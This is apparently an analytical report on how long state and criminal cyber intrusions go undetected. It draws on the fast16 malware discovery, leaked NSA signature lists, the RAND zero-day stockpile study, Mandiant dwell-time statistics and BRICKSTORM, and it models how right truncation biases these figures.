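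These precautions meant that a target could block an automatic installation just by running a listed firewall. An attacker who wanted to infect as many machines as possible would not have accepted that limitation, but it was a reasonable tradeoff for one interested in a few simulation teams.

### How the name and the file came together

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the NSA. One of them contained a list of driver names that helped NSA operators recognize other hackers' malware on a target. Most entries told operators what to do about the malware, but the one for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

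Accounts differ on how the researchers found the program. SentinelLABS describes a search for early Windows malware that used Lua, which turned up svcmgmt.exe. That file contained a path with the name fast16 in it, which connected it to the leak. NPR reports that Guerrero-Saade became fascinated by the strange entry and used the name to hunt for the file. Either way, the researchers needed both the name and the file, because they couldn't tell from the name what fast16 did, and the file by itself looked like old Windows software.

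According to Zero Day, Guerrero-Saade found the fast16 file in 2019 and repeatedly failed to decipher it. Progress came in 2026, when SentinelOne was testing whether AI tools could analyze malware. Zero Day credits the AI with helping to determine what fast16 did. NPR gives more of the credit to Guerrero-Saade's colleague Vitaly Kamluk, who spent about two weeks analyzing it himself so that he could judge the tools' answers, then had AI models check his work.

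By then the file had been public for almost a decade on VirusTotal, a site that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines. Anti Abuse, a small website, reports that VirusTotal's records date the main program's upload to October 8, 2016. MalwareBazaar (2026), a malware archive, includes a record from a vendor that first saw the driver two days later. Zero Day gives October 2017, but 2016 is better supported and fits SentinelLABS's description of "nearly a decade". The file was therefore publicly available about six months before its name leaked.

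Through all that time, the catalogs had almost nothing on the operation. SentinelLABS found no public reports and no named campaign, and only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the main program, with limited confidence. Detection was uneven even after publication. In the vendor's record in MalwareBazaar, 11 of 36 engines detect the driver. That record uses the name Fast16, so it was probably updated after the announcement. An automated test on April 27, 2026, found no threat. The driver does not work on Windows 7 or later, so the test may have missed its behavior by running on a newer system.

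The case shows that years can pass between one filter and the next on the way to a catalog. Someone had kept a copy by 2016, a researcher picked it out in 2019, and a successful investigation and a published report came only in 2026. Attribution is still unsettled. The NSA and the CIA told NPR that they had nothing to offer, and the nuclear analyst David Albright told Zero Day that Iran was the likely target but that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

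### When did anyone use it?

The compile dates are fairly reliable. Developers can fake timestamps, but the dates of all three components fall within three months of one another and match the period of the targeted software and operating systems. A forger would also have had to finish the forgery by October 2016. But a compile date only shows when someone built a program, and people may use it much later or never.

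Some coverage of fast16 did not distinguish between its development and its use. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* stated that attackers used it in 2005. SentinelLABS likewise wrote that fast16's code shows that states had developed and deployed this kind of sabotage by the mid-2000s, though code alone can't demonstrate deployment. A Slovenian news article, *Tajno orožje za napad na Iran, o katerem niso smeli govoriti* (2026), said there was no evidence that anyone had ever used fast16 for sabotage.

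That reading was defensible in April, but Symantec's later work makes it more likely that the malware was used. Symantec found separate groups of rules for up to ten builds of the simulation software, and the developers seem to have added rules for an older build after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers noticed something wrong, blamed the new version of their software and went back to the old one, and that the attackers then adapted. Nuclear analysts who worked with Symantec call fast16 a "multi-year sustained operation" in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*.

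The developers may instead have written rules for every build they could obtain, in whatever order they obtained them. Ten builds would then be evidence of thorough preparation, not that anyone was watching a particular team's computers.

The leaked NSA list also suggests that fast16 was used. Operators would need instructions about it only if they might find it on a real machine, and Zero Day treats the entry as evidence that someone had deployed it. This is reasonable, but the list gives no date, and the NSA may have included a program that was not yet in use.

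Nobody has published a log from a target's network, an account from a victim or evidence of a computer infected with fast16. Antiy states that Iranian investigators did not find fast16 when they examined their systems after Stuxnet was exposed. They may have missed it, or it may not have been there.

Someone probably used fast16, but there is no good evidence of when they started or how long they continued. If the attackers added rules one build at a time over several years, they must have started well before July 2005, because the driver compiled that month already contains all 101 rules. The operation would then have stayed hidden for longer than the compile date suggests. If nobody used fast16, there was no intrusion to detect, and the case shows only that a weapon can remain unknown for two decades.

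### Antiy's objections

Antiy responded on April 25, 2026, two days after SentinelLABS published its analysis. It praised the technical work but disputed the claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. The five-year figure runs from the year developers compiled fast16 to the year VirusBlokAda exposed Stuxnet. Antiy pointed out that preparations for Stuxnet were under way by 2005, that some of its resource files date from 2003, and that it was in Iran by 2007.

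The main fast16 program dates from August 2005 and the first Stuxnet domains from November 2005, so the two projects seem to have been in development at about the same time. Zero Day reached the same conclusion. Symantec gives a gap of about two years, but it compares the date when fast16 was compiled with the date when Stuxnet became active. Antiy makes a similar mistake when it says it is "certain" that attackers deployed fast16 before Stuxnet, since nobody has found dated evidence of fast16's deployment.

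Antiy also rejects the idea, which it attributes to some media outlets and people in the industry, that American offensive cyber operations began in 2005. If the Equation Group belongs to the NSA, its earlier activity supports Antiy on this point.

Much of the response concerns motive. Antiy calls the publication "psychological warfare", timed to intimidate Iran during a period of high tension with the United States and Israel. It cites SentinelOne's American government contracts and its staff's government connections. The tension was real, but this evidence of intent is circumstantial, and the researchers have given a more ordinary explanation for the timing, that their analysis had been stuck until that year. Antiy also has an interest in the dispute. It says that a SentinelOne researcher had publicly attacked its term for the most capable attackers, and that SentinelOne had named it in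 a report on Chinese security firms.

Motive has little bearing on whether the technical findings are true. The file was on VirusTotal years before the crisis, and other analysts have examined the code themselves. Reversemode independently reconstructed the tampering, and Symantec identified its purpose in more detail than SentinelLABS had. Motive could influence which old operations are published and when, and that choice affects what reaches a catalog.

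Symantec's findings also undercut some of Antiy's technical claims. Antiy described the alterations as extremely small, often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, but Symantec found rules that can reduce a value to a tenth of its true size or less. Antiy also took the apparent targeting of PKPM, a Chinese package for designing buildings and bridges, as a sign of a broad plan against infrastructure. Symantec confirmed only LS-DYNA and AUTODYN as targets, though it said some of the patterns may belong to other programs.

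### What late discoveries can establish

Case reports like these are strong evidence that operations can stay hidden for years. In 2009, no public report described malware that wrecked centrifuges or falsified simulations, even though the centrifuge malware was already at work in Iran and somebody had already built the other program. The absence of a technique from the catalogs was therefore poor evidence that no attacker could carry it out.

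These three cases are of little use for estimating how often operations stay hidden for years, because nobody knows how many from the same period are still undiscovered. They are also famous partly because they stayed hidden for so long, so their average time to discovery would be a poor estimate for operations in general.

The three cases are also not independent samples. All probably involve the United States or its allies, and two may well be parts of the same campaign against Iran's nuclear program. The three operations began when far fewer organizations monitored their networks closely. An attacker with less money, or one starting today, might not be able to hide for as long.

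The longest known lag between an operation's start and its discovery is not an upper limit. The Equation Group would have looked like the extreme case until April 2026, when fast16 displaced it. Another discovery could displace fast16, since any operation that began at the same time and is still hidden has already gone undetected for longer.

Right truncation can also make detection appear to improve when it has not. Suppose half of the operations begun in 2005 stay hidden for 5 years and half for 20, and the same is true of operations begun in 2016. By late 2026, researchers know about all of the 2005 operations, which have an average lag of 12.5 years. They know about only the 2016 operations that stayed hidden for 5 years, because the rest will not surface until 2036. The average lag appears to have fallen from 12.5 years to 5, although attackers are hiding just as well as before. The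 median dwell times that incident responders publish can show the same false improvement.

The lags below end in the month when someone publicly identified the operation or, for Stuxnet's later versions, first detected it. Lags for the same case differ by years depending on whether they start from preparation, use or the arrival of a copy in a public archive. Only the rows that start from use approximate dwell time.

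| Case | Starting event | What it is evidence of | Start | Exposure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Registration of control domains | Preparation | November 2005 | June 2010 | 4 years 7 months |
| Stuxnet | Installation in Iran | Use | Fall 2007 | June 2010 | Just under 3 years |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | Copy reaches a scanning service | Availability to researchers | November 2007 | February 2013 | 5 years 3 months |
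| Equation Group | Oldest domain registrations | Possible preparation | 1996 | February 2015 | 18 to 19 years |
| Equation Group | First reported deployment of EquationLaser | Use | 2001 | February 2015 | 13 to 14 years |
| fast16 | Compilation of the driver | Development | July 2005 | April 2026 | 20 years 9 months |
| fast16 | Copy reaches VirusTotal | Availability to researchers | October 2016 | April 2026 | 9 years 6 months |
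| fast16 | First deployment | Use | Unknown | April 2026 | Unknown |

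## Records from the attackers' side: leaks and private exploit stockpiles

The name fast16 became public in files from Territorial Dispute, an NSA project whose scripts checked for other attackers on computers the agency's hackers had broken into. The NSA could add an operation to its list even if the victim never noticed the intrusion, hired investigators or agreed to publication. Public catalogs can miss such operations, so comparing them with the NSA's list can reveal some of what they missed.

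*Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) describes how one intelligence agency can watch another's hacking. Malware usually sends stolen data to a control server, and the attackers connect to that server to collect it. An agency with access to internet cables or to a hosting company can copy the data as it enters or leaves the server. It can also break into the server, install its own program and record the stolen data and who logs in. A single server can therefore expose many victims, including some with no security software.

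### Territorial Dispute

The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* traces the project to 2007, when hackers, probably Chinese, stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from American defense contractors. According to the article's intelligence sources, the NSA set up a team to detect such thefts as they happened instead of years later. The team later also warned NSA hackers about other intruders on a target's machine, who could steal the agency's tools or watch its operations. A careless intruder could also prompt an investigation that exposed the NSA as well.

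The files that the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017 include a script with 45 signatures, each a small set of indicators for one group or tool. The signatures have numbers instead of names, so outsiders could not tell whom the NSA was tracking. CrySyS Lab, a university security laboratory in Budapest, and the Hungarian company Ukatemi spent about a year trying to find out and released their results in March 2018. A separate file lists more than 5,000 names of drivers and other programs, including fast16, according to *King of the hill* (Guerrero-Saade, 2020).

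The Shadow Brokers probably stole the files in 2013, so The Intercept concludes that the NSA was tracking at least 45 state-backed operations that year. Dark Reading's *Kaspersky Analysis Shines Light on DarkUniverse APT Group* gives the number as 44. Both counts include operations by the United States and its allies as well as its rivals.

For most groups, the NSA used only two to five indicators, such as a file name or a change to the system's settings, while outside researchers often collect dozens or hundreds. A former intelligence official told The Intercept that a few telltale signs are enough to find a group. That may be true for a hacker scanning a machine, but so few indicators gave the Hungarian researchers very little to work from. They looked for known malware that matched each set of indicators, then checked whether anyone had linked that malware to a group.

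The NSA team added signatures in order, so the numbering helps date them. Researchers identified signature 1, from 2007, as Agent.btz, a worm that got into a classified American military network. Signature 8 detects Stuxnet, and a former official said the team added it in 2010 to help with the cleanup after the worm spread out of control. Signatures with higher numbers should therefore date from 2010 or later. If so, the list took about three years to reach 8 entries and about three more to reach 45. State hacking may have become more common over that time, or the NSA may have become better at finding it.

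The researchers definitively identified only a handful of the groups but had plausible guesses about many others. Their most striking match was signature 25, which they linked to Dark Hotel, a group that spies on executives and government agencies, mostly in Asia. The NSA appears to have been tracking some of the group's tools in 2011, about three years before Kaspersky exposed it. The 2011 date is an estimate, but the match is good evidence that a secret record can be well ahead of the public one. Dark Hotel had probably been active since 2007, so even the NSA may have taken about four years to add it to its records.

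### Why an unmatched signature may not be an unknown attacker

Many of the roughly 40 signatures without a definite match may belong to attackers that researchers already know, so their number is not a reliable count of operations missing from the public record. Malware authors often copy the names of ordinary system files, so a file name alone may not identify a particular program. A well-documented group would stay unmatched if the NSA had picked a file that no public report mentions. Vendors also hold many malware samples that they have never linked to a group, and the Hungarian team hoped that its work would help classify hundreds of them.

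Signature 27 may be such a case. In 2018, Kaspersky matched it to a set of spying tools active from 2009 to 2017. Kaspersky's *DarkUniverse* describes the tools and attributes them, with medium confidence, to ItaDuke, a group known since 2013. If that is right, public catalogs already listed the attacker but lacked one of its longest-running operations.

Signature 37 shows the opposite error, in which analysts mistake an uncatalogued attacker for a known one. CrySyS Lab matched the signature to malware from IronTiger, a Chinese group, because of a file on VirusTotal. According to Sophos' *Shadow Broker leaked NSA files point to unknown APT group*, Guerrero-Saade found that this file was a copy of a McAfee installer's memory. He traced the signature to a group nobody had publicly described, which he named Nazar in Epic Turla's *Nazar* (2020). Its files contain Persian text, and SecurityWeek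 reports that he dates most of its activity to between 2010 and 2013. The group remained missing from the catalogs for more than six years after that activity.

These corrections make it hard to calculate a detection rate from the list, but the list does show that several operations escaped public notice for years while at least one agency knew about them.

### What the NSA missed or left out

The NSA's list also has gaps. The scripts look for specific file names and settings, so they can find only malware that the NSA already knows about. Guerrero-Saade contrasts this with a Canadian system described in slides that Edward Snowden leaked. In that system, programs on hacked machines sent information to a central server, which searched it for signs of other attackers.

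Some of the gaps in the NSA's list may be deliberate. Regin, the platform Kaspersky was studying when it found the Equation Group, appears in neither the signatures nor the longer list of programs. The NSA must have known about it, because the United States and its closest allies used it to develop tools together, and other files in the leak share code with it. Guerrero-Saade suggests that the agency kept the details from its own operators so that one leak would not expose everything. An analyst who treated the list as everything the NSA knew would wrongly conclude that the agency did not know about Regin.

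Other gaps look more like ignorance. The list contains only a few old components from the Lamberts, a family of advanced spying tools. It labels some of them friendly and others unknown, and Guerrero-Saade thinks that the NSA did not know about most of the family. Not all of the list's 5,000 names refer to malware, either. Operators were told to withdraw from machines that contained certain unfamiliar files, some of which turned out to be common CD-burning programs.

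The NSA's choice of targets also affected what it saw. Guerrero-Saade, quoted in the Thai government agency ETDA's catalog of threat groups, suggests that the NSA may have noticed Nazar when Western researchers did not because the malware appeared only on Iranian computers that the NSA had also hacked. He also suggests, with low confidence, that Nazar was an Iranian system for monitoring people inside the country. Security vendors had few customers in places like Iran, while the NSA had good reason to look there. The NSA may have paid much less attention to attackers who broke into, say, hospitals in South America.

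### A private collection of exploits

Attackers' secret records can show what share of their exploits defenders know about. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and some organizations stockpile exploits for flaws that software makers have not fixed. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, obtained data on one such stockpile from a source it code-named BUSBY. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analyzed more than 200 exploits from this stockpile, dating from 2002 to 2016.

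Ordinary studies of zero-days start with flaws that are already public, so they suffer from right truncation. BUSBY's records also included flaws that were still secret. Suppose a team has four exploits. Outsiders discover one of the flaws after one year and another after three. The other two are still secret when the study ends, after two and five years. The public record contains only the first two lifespans, which average two years. The team can count all four, which total 11 years with two discoveries. That suggests an average life of 5.5 years if the risk of discovery is constant.

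Ablon and Bogart used a model of this kind on 127 exploits and estimated an average life of 6.9 years. Their range of 5.39 to 8.84 years must describe the uncertainty in the average, because individual exploits varied much more. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

Over half of the flaws were still publicly unknown in March 2016, according to the study's summary. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) and Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power* both give 40 percent. The difference may come from flaws that are hard to classify. For example, some disappeared from the latest version of a program when its maker rewrote the code, but attackers could still exploit them in older versions.

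Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often other people discover the same flaw and make it public. In a typical year, this happened to about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the collection that were still secret. The figure was less than 1 percent for a typical 90-day period and 40 percent over the full 14 years. An owner of 100 secret exploits would therefore expect about 94 of the flaws to remain unknown to the public a year later.

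Even the flaws that became public revealed little about the stockpile. When a researcher reports a flaw and the maker fixes it, defenders learn that the flaw existed, but they usually don't learn whether anyone already had an exploit for it, or who. The owner can also replace a lost exploit quickly. After BUSBY's researchers found a usable flaw, writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

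The public flaws could still be a fair sample of the secret ones if every kind of flaw were equally likely to become public. Ablon and Bogart found no type of flaw, software or exploit that clearly lasted longer than others, and The Intercept (2017) notes that neither severe flaws nor those in popular programs tended to be fixed faster. But Ablon and Bogart caution that they had too few discoveries to rule out such differences. The source of an exploit did seem to affect how long it lasted. Those that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people knew about them. The public record may therefore overrepresent exploits that circulate among several buyers and underrepresent those that one organization finds and keeps.

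The 5.7 percent figure is weaker evidence of how often attackers find the same flaws. RAND's data do not record an overlap when two governments discover a flaw and both keep it secret, so secret arsenals may have more in common than the figure suggests. BUSBY may also be unusual. Its researchers may look for different flaws and use different methods than people who intend to publish, which Ablon and Bogart suggest as a reason for the low rediscovery rate. A less skilled team might find more of the flaws that others find.

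The RAND study does not measure how often defenders detect attacks, either. An exploit can stay secret because its owner never uses it, and defenders can catch an intruder without finding out which flaw let them in. Ablon and Bogart also note that many attacks, perhaps most, use flaws that are already public. The results are therefore strong evidence that defenders know little about a capable attacker's stock of zero-days, but weak evidence about how many intrusions they miss.

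### Longhorn and Vault 7

Defenders can know a lot about a secret hacking program without knowing who runs it. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a set of documents on hacking tools that it attributed to the CIA. The next month, Symantec's report *Longhorn* linked the tools to a group whose malware the company had been blocking for three years. Symantec had found the group's tools on 40 targets in 16 countries.

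The best evidence for the match came from a leaked changelog for a program called Fluxwire, which gave the release date of each version. Symantec compared it with samples of a Longhorn tool it called Corentry. The developers had compiled Corentry 3.0.0 on August 23, 2013, the date the changelog gives for Fluxwire 3.0.0. Versions 3.1.0 and 3.1.1 came a day after their listed dates. The changelog and the samples also both show a change to the same Microsoft compiler on February 25, 2015. Two unrelated programs would be very unlikely to match this closely.

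Long before the leak, Symantec had concluded that Longhorn was a well-resourced organization that gathered intelligence, and had found signs that it came from an English-speaking country in North America. The malware used an abbreviation for the days of the week that is common in North American college timetables, and one of its code words was SCOOBYSNACK. But Symantec had not publicly linked the group to a particular agency. Even after the leak, it did not confirm that the documents came from the CIA, according to SC Media's *Symantec links Vault 7 actor to in-the-wild attacks from ‘Longhorn’ threat group*.

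The leaked document also shows roughly how much Symantec had missed. The company's comparison includes samples from five of the listed versions and none from at least five others. Those samples cover only about 18 months of development that ran from January 2011 to November 2015. Symantec first noticed Longhorn in 2014, when the group used a zero-day hidden in a Word document, although it had been active since at least 2011 and possibly since 2007.

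Longhorn is the group that Kaspersky calls the Lamberts, whose tools the NSA's list covered poorly. In this case, a commercial vendor had a better record of the malware than the NSA did. If WikiLeaks was right about the CIA, the NSA's instructions to its hackers treated another American agency's malware as unknown while the vendor was collecting samples of it.

Symantec could make the comparison only because it already had samples. If Vault 7 described a tool that no vendor had seen, Symantec would have had nothing to match it against and nothing to announce. The documents Symantec used also don't list the group's victims, so they don't show whether the 40 targets were most of the total or a small fraction.

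### Which attackers' records become public

Leaks are not a random sample of attackers. Territorial Dispute and Vault 7 both appear to come from American agencies, which write a lot down, and Guerrero-Saade observes that some of the most organized attackers have also suffered the most leaks. A small team that keeps few documents may hide just as well and have nothing to leak. BUSBY's data was not leaked. The group chose to share it, which a group in the middle of an important operation would be unlikely to do.

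Publication also changes the public record that analysts want to test. Researchers found DarkUniverse and Nazar because they had the leaked signatures to search for. A catalog that now includes those groups overlaps more with the NSA's list than it did before April 2017, so a fair test has to use the catalog as it stood before that date.

Careless attackers are easier for both vendors and spies to notice, so a capture-recapture estimate from the older catalogs and the NSA's list would probably put the total number of operations too low.

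## Incident-response statistics: how long attackers stay before they are found

Leaks give outsiders a detailed view of a few attackers. Incident responders usually know less about each attacker, but they see many more victims and can estimate the dwell time for most of them. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, now part of Google, which has published statistics on its investigations since 2010.

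Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get hired by foreign companies and earn money for the regime. Victims noticed 52 percent of the intrusions themselves, up from 43 percent in 2024. They learned of another 34 percent from outsiders such as the police or a security company, and of the remaining 14 percent from the attackers, typically through a ransom note.

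All of these figures describe only intrusions that somebody found.

### From 416 days to 14

Mandiant's *M-Trends* series began in 2010 with a report on APTs, but its oldest median dwell time comes from the report on 2011. Attackers that year had been on the victim's network for a median of 416 days before they were found, and 94 percent of victims learned about the intrusion from someone else.

The table shows how the figures have changed since then. "Told by others" includes cases where the attackers announced themselves, and a dash means the 2026 report gives no figure.

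| Year of cases | Median days, all | Median days, told by others | Median days, found by victim | Share found by victim | Share over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% | – |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% | – |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% | – |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 320 | 56 | 47% | – |
| 2016 | 99 | 107 | 80 | 53% | – |
| 2017 | 101 | 186 | 57.5 | 62% | – |
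| 2018 | 78 | 184 | 50.5 | 59% | 32% |
| 2019 | 56 | 141 | 30 | 47% | 30% |
| 2020 | 24 | 73 | 12 | 59% | 21% |
| 2021 | 21 | 28 | 18 | 53% | 19% |
| 2022 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 37% | 18% |
| 2023 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 46% | 12% |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 43% | 13% |
| 2025 | 14 | 25 | 9 | 52% | 12% |

News coverage from the time matches the early rows. *Security Breaches Still a Major Issue for Businesses* (Eddy, 2014) gave the same medians for 2011 to 2013. SecurityWeek gave the same medians for 2014 and 2015, but dated the 416-day figure a year too late.

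Mandiant's series may not have measured the same interval throughout. The report on 2011 gives 416 days under a question about the time from the earliest evidence of compromise to Mandiant's involvement, but the caption describes the figure as the time before detection. A victim can take weeks to hire a responder, so the time until Mandiant's involvement would be longer than the time until detection, which is all Mandiant now counts. That difference could explain a small part of the early decline but is unlikely to explain a fall of 400 days.

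The table also shows that victims have not become steadily better at noticing intruders. *M-Trends 2026*, a blog post by the vice president of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), cites the rise from 43 to 52 percent as evidence that organizations are improving their internal visibility. But victims found 62 percent of the intrusions in 2017, and the share has gone up and down since.

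### How ransomware changes the median

The median stay could have fallen from 416 days to 14 without defenders catching every kind of attacker faster, because a median also depends on which kinds of attack are in the caseload. If an incident-response company handles 60 intrusions by spies, who each stay for 200 days, and 40 by extortionists, who each stay for 5, the median is 200 days. If the next year it handles 40 by spies and 60 by extortionists, the median falls to 5 days, even if the spies now stay for 300.

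Mandiant's real caseload has shifted this way. Its report on 2011 focused on financial crime and economic espionage, in which attackers profit from staying hidden. Ransomware groups have to reveal themselves to get paid. In 2025, attackers alerted the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases, after a median of five days, and no ransomware case lasted more than a year.

Ransomware alone doesn't explain today's low median. It accounted for only 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Defenders detected 40.5 percent of the other cases within a week and 59.2 percent within 30 days, so the median without ransomware also lies between 8 and 30 days. Some of the other cases were also extortion, in which attackers stole data and demanded money to keep it private. Others may have been ordinary intrusions that defenders caught quickly.

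Some figures suggest that detection has really improved. Victims who found an intruder themselves took a median of 56 days in 2015 and 9 in 2025. The share of intrusions that lasted more than six months fell from 32 percent in 2018 to 12 percent in 2025, or 13 percent excluding ransomware cases. But these figures also depend on the mix of cases, since adding short intrusions lowers the share of long ones even if the number of long ones stays the same.

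Defenders may well catch spies faster than they did in 2011, but the 416 days for that year and the 122 days for espionage in 2025 are not directly comparable. The 2011 figure includes criminals and may run to a later point than detection. A better test would follow the median for espionage alone from year to year, although it would still cover only spies who were caught.

Victims' locations also affect the median. In 2016, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported Mandiant's regional medians of 520 days in Asia and the Pacific and 469 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The global median was then about 150 days, so a company's global figure could have risen just because it took on more clients in those regions, even if attackers behaved the same. Regional figures are also unstable. Bisson (2018) reported that the figure for Asia and the Pacific rose from 172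 days to 489 in 2017, while Mandiant's global median rose by only two days.

### Why did the median rise in 2025?

Mandiant has explained the increase from 11 to 14 days in two ways. Kutscher writes that it probably reflects "growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". Mantiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the version of the report for executives, also describes attackers who stay hidden for longer, but attributes the higher median to the number of long-running cases the company handled, mostly involving espionage and North Korean IT workers.

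Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications for defenders. If attackers have become better at hiding, defenses have not kept up. If Mandiant handled more long-running cases, there may have been more spies, or defenders may have found more of the spies who were already there, in which case a higher median would be a sign of progress.

For example, suppose that defenders find five intrusions, which lasted 3, 6, 11, 20 and 60 days. The median is 11 days. They then search more thoroughly and find two more, which lasted 200 and 500 days. The median rises to 20 days, which looks worse, even though the attackers hid no better and the defenders have now found more of the intrusions.

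In 2017, the median time attackers went undetected in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175. Mandiant's Stuart McKenzie told reporters that he was disappointed but, according to Bisson, he also saw a positive side in the growing number of historic cases. In 2011, Mandiant handled a record number of intrusions that came to light while one company was absorbing another. It attributed the record to buyers getting better at checking for intruders and attackers breaking into a wider range of companies. One buyer found an intruder because it searched every company it acquired before connecting the networks, even when nothing looked wrong.

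Some evidence suggests that attackers evaded defenses better in 2025. Mandiant found Beacon, a well-known program for controlling hacked computers, in 28 percent of its investigations in 2021 but in 2 percent in 2025. Many attackers now prefer to use the victim's own administrative tools, which look less suspicious, or devices that ordinary security software can't monitor.

Other figures fit the caseload explanation better. Victims found a larger share of intrusions themselves, and their median time to do so fell from 10 days to 9, which is the opposite of what we would expect if attackers had become much better at evading them. The whole increase in the overall median came from cases in which someone else alerted the victim, where the median rose from 11 days to 25. Espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 percent of the groups that Mandiant encountered, while financially motivated groups fell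 from 55 to 41 percent. These percentages count groups rather than intrusions, but they suggest that the caseload moved back toward attackers who stay longer.

The share of intrusions that lasted more than six months fell from 13.4 to 11.6 percent. The growth was in intrusions that lasted between a week and six months, a range that includes a typical espionage case of 122 days.

The three-day increase in the median was also small. Defenders detected 45.1 percent of intrusions within a week in 2024 and 41.5 percent in 2025, while the share detected within 30 days hardly changed, from 62.7 to 61.6 percent. When nearly half of intrusions are detected within a week, a shift of a few percentage points is enough to move the median by three days. The data are therefore too weak to show that attackers in general are hiding better, and the change in caseload probably explains most of the increase.

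### Right truncation

Right truncation makes recorded dwell times too short even when the mix of attackers is stable, and a simple model shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose that intrusions begin at a steady rate over two years (730 days), and that defenders have a 1 in 400 chance of finding each intruder on any given day. Dwell times then follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 400 days. At the end of the two years, an analyst collects every intrusion that defenders have found.

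An intrusion that began s days into the period has had 730 − s days in which to be discovered. The chance that it is in the data is

1 − e^(−(730 − s)/400)

For an intrusion that began on the first day, this is 84 percent. For one that began halfway through, it is 60 percent, and for one that began 30 days before the end, it is only 7 percent. The average over all starting dates is

1 − (400/730) × (1 − e^(−730/400)) = 0.54

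so the analyst has 54 percent of the intrusions.

Long intrusions are the most likely to be missing. One that lasts d days can be in the data only if it began in the first 730 − d days. An intrusion of 30 days could have begun at almost any time, but one of 700 days must have begun in the first month. The number of recorded intrusions of length d is therefore proportional to

(730 − d) × e^(−d/400)

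for d up to 730, and the mean of this distribution is about 179 days. Of 1,000 intrusions, the analyst would have about 540 with a mean of 179 days. The other 460 are still running and will last about 660 days on average. The median is too low as well, at 141 days instead of 277.

Counting the same group of intrusions two years later gives a better estimate, because 93 percent will be in the data and their mean stay will be about 321 days. But a report published in the meantime will make attackers look less than half as persistent as they are. Other such averages, including the average campaign length of 137 days in a study of 1,509 published reports and any average detection lag for AI agents, also leave out cases that have not ended or come to light.

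M-Trends groups intrusions by the year of the investigation, not the year they began, and this changes the effect. If intrusions have begun at the same rate for many years, old ones that are finally found make up for recent ones that are still hidden, and the average for each year is correct. If the number of new intrusions is growing, the old ones only partly make up for the hidden ones, because fewer intrusions began in the past. For example, if the number doubles every year in the model above, the intrusions that defenders find in any one year have a mean dwell time of about 227 days, although the true mean is still 400. Growth in cybercrime can therefore make all attackers look easier to catch, and a decline would make them look harder to catch.

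An analyst who is sure that dwell times are exponential can correct for right truncation by working backward from the shape of the recorded data. But the correction does not apply to intruders whom nobody will ever find. Suppose there were 2,000 intrusions instead of 1,000 and half were undetectable. The analyst would still expect 540 records with a mean of 179 days, and could not tell from those records that the other 1,000 intrusions existed.

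### BRICKSTORM and the ninety-day log

The data can also be missing the beginning of an intrusion. Suspected Chinese espionage groups have used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets attackers return to a computer and control it), against American law firms, software companies and other businesses. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) found that the attackers went undetected for 393 days on average.

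The attackers avoided detection mainly by installing BRICKSTORM on network appliances, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, and on the systems that manage virtual machines. Companies run monitoring software on their laptops and servers, but it usually doesn't work on these devices, and many companies don't have a complete list of them. The attackers then used stolen passwords to move around the network. In at least two cases, they copied an entire virtual server, such as the one that holds the company's passwords, and took files from the copy without switching it on, so its security software never ran.

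Many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, according to Mandiant. If an intrusion lasts 393 days, those logs cover less than the last quarter of it. Some organizations keep logs for 360 days, which still leaves out the first month, when the attackers got in. Monitoring software makes detailed records of activity on each computer, but these often last only 7 to 30 days.

Yoder and colleagues therefore often could not determine how the attackers had entered. In at least one case, they confirmed that the attackers had used a zero-day to get in. Other evidence suggested entry through devices at the edge of the network, but they could not prove that the attackers had exploited a flaw in those devices.

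The missing logs also mean the true average dwell time is probably longer than 393 days. In several cases the attackers had already removed BRICKSTORM from the infected computers, and investigators found it only in old backups. Without the backups, they might have concluded that those computers had never had it.

It can also be hard to tell when an intrusion ends. At one victim, the attackers installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had started and set it to stay silent until a date months later. If responders had missed that copy, they would have recorded the intrusion as over while it was still going on.

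Yoder and colleagues saw no malware sample or control domain reused against a second victim, so indicators from earlier cases would have been of little use to the next target. The researchers recommended searching instead for suspicious behavior and for more general patterns in the program's code. Several of Mandiant's customers found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups for such patterns. Each old intrusion found this way adds a long dwell time to the statistics, but BRICKSTORM appeared in only about 1.2 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, too few to explain much of that year's increase.

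### Volt Typhoon

Some intruders have stayed far longer. In February 2024, the United States and several allies published CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group. American investigators had found signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. In Mandiant's data for 2025, only 0.2 percent of intrusions lasted that long.

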